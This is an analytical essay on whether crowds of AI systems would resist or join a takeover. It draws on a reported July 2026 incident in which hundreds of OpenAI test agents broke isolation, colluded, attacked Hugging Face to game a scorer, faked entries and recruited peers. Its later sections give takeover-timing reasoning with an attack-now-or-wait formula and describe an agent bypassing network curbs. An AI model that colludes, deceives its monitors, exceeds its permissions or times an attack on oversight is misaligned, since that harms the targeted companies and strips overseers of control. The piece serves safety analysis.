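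Drexler's case against collusion relies on making this kind of trust difficult. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which he adapted from a chapter of his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, lists conditions that make collusion fragile. Collusion is more fragile when it requires many AIs, when a single defector would ruin the plan, and when the AIs have different histories and opposed objectives. Limiting their communication, giving them separate one-off decisions, and keeping them from learning much about one another's circumstances also make it harder to sustain.

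Drexler argues that developers have practical reasons to get proposals from several different AIs and have others look for mistakes, because this produces better answers. He says results are also more reliable if each AI starts every problem without remembering the last. He concludes that people could use even untrustworthy superintelligent systems to work on AI safety, because the systems would expose one another's deceptions.

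This argument is convincing for groups of AIs that people have carefully assembled for a purpose, but less so for the AIs that happen to be working in an economy. Companies tend to buy whichever model is best, connect it to the internet and let it deal with other companies' AIs, so the AIs may be similar and in constant contact. Also, while one informant can ruin a secret plot, an open takeover attempt could succeed even if half of the AIs stood aside. Very capable AIs might also find ways to communicate that the people who separated them had not thought of.

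A coalition of AIs might leave people with something. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses a simple economic model to argue that, under surprisingly weak conditions, even an acquisitive superintelligence would not take everything. But people could still be left with very little.

They could also lose out without any plot to take over. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a world whose defences contain every attempt at runaway growth. The AIs there trade by methods too fast and complicated for people to use, and the ones that gather resources most aggressively gradually displace the rest. The author guesses that most people would die or die out within decades, but is very uncertain. Resistance to takeovers would not prevent this, because nobody would attempt one.

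### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's security tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident is unusually good evidence about whether AI systems would join in, because hundreds of agents had the chance to take part in something they knew their task did not allow.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Each had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning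 and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about an automated scorer, not to seize power. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

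The rate of 700 out of 1,200 can't be generalized to all AI agents, because most of the agents that found the messages were already looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, only 3.5% of them attacked. But most of the others never found the messages, so they couldn't join or refuse. The 533 agents that were already using the message board at least four hours before the attack began provide a better measure of willingness. Over 90% of them quickly joined, although some may have taken part only briefly.

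The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help one another. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might partly explain this. At least one agent refused, but the attack went on without it. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, that agent called the activity malicious.

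Most of Drexler's conditions for fragile collusion were missing.

| Condition | Collusion is harder if | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Many must take part | About 700 took part |
| Effect of a refusal | One defector ruins the plan | The attack continued after an agent refused |
| Similarity | The AIs have different histories and opposed aims | About 95% were copies of one model, and most wanted to fool the same scorer |
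| Communication | People can restrict it | OpenAI intended to isolate the agents, but they found a way to talk |
| Decisions | Each is separate and hard for others to observe | The agents worked together for days and could read one another's messages |
| Shared knowledge | The AIs know little about their common situation | The agents pooled what they learned |

Having many agents gave little protection because so many were alike and no single agent's refusal made a difference. OpenAI had not built the kind of system Drexler recommends, so the incident doesn't refute him. But the isolation that was supposed to be in place failed, so his conditions protect people only if people can enforce those conditions against the AIs.

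The investigation also provided some evidence about how well AI systems monitor each other. The records were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attackers ran on. These copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reviewing the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second AI to recheck the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, since other agents had approved it.

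METR found no sign that either reviewer lied, though it could not rule out deception. Poor judgement would be enough to explain what happened. Even so, defenders can't rely on weaker AI to raise the alarm if it tends to accept the attackers' explanations.

### Near-copies and rivals

All the agents that METR identified were OpenAI's. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Two different models therefore cooperated, but they may have shared much of their training.

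Copies of Sol may have been less willing to join than copies of the other model. They produced about 10% of the 1,196 records that METR received from a search for agents using the main message board, but made up only about 5% of the attackers. METR doesn't make this comparison, and the Sol agents might instead have found the messages later or had less time.

The incident is strong evidence that near-copies of a model can cooperate on something they know is outside their instructions, but only weak evidence of what AIs from Google or Anthropic would have done in the same position. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, so OpenAI's agents are not the only ones to find ways to talk to one another, though helping a rival developer's agents would be a further step.

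Developers train their models on much of the same text and copy one another's methods, which could give the models a similar inclination to help other AIs. But OpenAI's agents also had a common interest, because a good way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. An AI guarding a bank's network would have nothing obvious to gain by helping another company's AI break in.

Developers could test this more directly by putting agents from several companies into the same simulated incident and giving each a private way to alert a person. They could then vary the mix of models and count how many agents join, stand aside or report what is happening. The difference between standing aside and reporting is especially important because the crowded-world argument depends on AI systems actively resisting a takeover.

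### Waiting for a better moment

As Yudkowsky argued, an AI that expects to lose has good reason to behave well until its chances improve. If every dangerous AI did so, people would not learn whether their defences worked until some AI was confident of getting past them.

An AI has more reason to wait if it is likely to be able to act later. Let *p* be its chance of success now, *q* its chance later, and *k* the probability that it will still be in a position to act. If it gains nothing by staying loyal, it should wait when *k* × *q* is greater than *p*. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance in a year. If *k* is 80%, waiting gives it a 48% chance. If *k* is only 5%, because its developer will almost certainly replace it before then, waiting gives it a 3% chance and it should attack now.

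Developers now replace their best models every few months, so *k* could be low for most dangerous AIs. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. The group's research sometimes required an agent to risk failing its own task. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that were running out of budget, and so had little left to lose, and pressed them to volunteer.

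The same behaviour also counts against the argument's assumption that an AI cares only about what happens to itself, since these agents gave up their own chances to help the others. An AI that cared about its peers or successors could be content to wait even if its developer was about to shut it down, because later AIs could carry on. One of the main coordinators in the incident was the chosen successor of the agent that had started the message board.

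A better reason to expect early attacks is that some AIs will misjudge their chances. Suppose each AI has a 2% chance of wrongly believing that it can win and attacking too soon. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one does this is 87%. With only ten, as in Kokotajlo's picture of the industry, it is 18%. A diverse crowd of AIs therefore makes early warnings more likely, but a million copies of one model may add very little to that chance.

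The Hugging Face agents made several mistakes of this kind. They worked hard to get around a check that did not exist, and they attacked a company that could notice them and shut them out. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, says she personally thinks the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, and could easily have been sneakier if they had wanted to fool people instead of the scorer. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked entries. The faked entries METR found were small and easy to spot, but more extensive faking would have been harder to detect.

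Small failures give people something to learn from, but people may learn to remove only the symptoms. Christiano worried that if people became good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one. People would catch and retrain an AI that behaved badly at every chance, but one that waited would survive. After enough rounds of retraining, a year without failures could mean either that the AIs were safe or that the remaining dangerous ones were still waiting.

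An AI could also wait for a crisis before acting. Christiano expected an unrecoverable failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when people were already struggling to cope. Governments that would have worked together against an AI in peacetime might then suspect one another, and defences that had worked for years under normal conditions might never have been tested in a crisis.

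### Whether people would act on a warning

The people who run the weaker systems also have to act on the warnings they get. Evidence from the months after the Hugging Face attack suggests that the response was real but limited.

Hugging Face, the victim, responded before OpenAI, the developer. The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and twelve days after the first message on the main board. Citing a later OpenAI talk, METR notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face had shut them out.

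This partly supports the crowded-world argument, because an independent company stopped the attack on its own systems without knowing who the attacker was. But agents acting for a common purpose had more than a week to work inside the systems of the company that was supposed to control them, and an AI planning a takeover through its developer could do a lot in that time.

OpenAI then took some costly steps. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). But on 3 September, little more than six weeks after tracing the attack to its agents, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cyber risk.

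On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

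The warnings changed what the company did, and it responded more broadly to the September failure than to the July attack. It is less clear whether the changes made anyone much safer. The first pause did not prevent the second failure, and delaying a model doesn't repair a hospital's network or let a rival developer inspect OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also chose these measures itself and could reverse them if a competitor moved ahead.

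On 12 September Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, committed his company to having independent evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Such evaluators could help guard against a takeover that began inside a developer.

How much it helps depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see. For the July investigation, OpenAI set the range of dates and agreed with METR on seven questions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR said the report noted any omission that was important to its conclusions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

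The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations to cover such questions and accepts that the investigations could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the report wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the American agency that investigates air crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies refused.

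Cotra thinks the July attack may be the last clear warning. She wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is only an impression, since there is no scale for measuring it. More specifically, she predicts that within six months leading AI agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden, unauthorised operation inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into the operation and weaken the systems meant to catch them.

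If she is right, the next serious incident could be much harder to notice. Hugging Face had good reason to look for the July attackers and tell the public about them, because they had broken into its systems. A hidden operation that stayed inside its developer's network would have no outside victim to raise the alarm.
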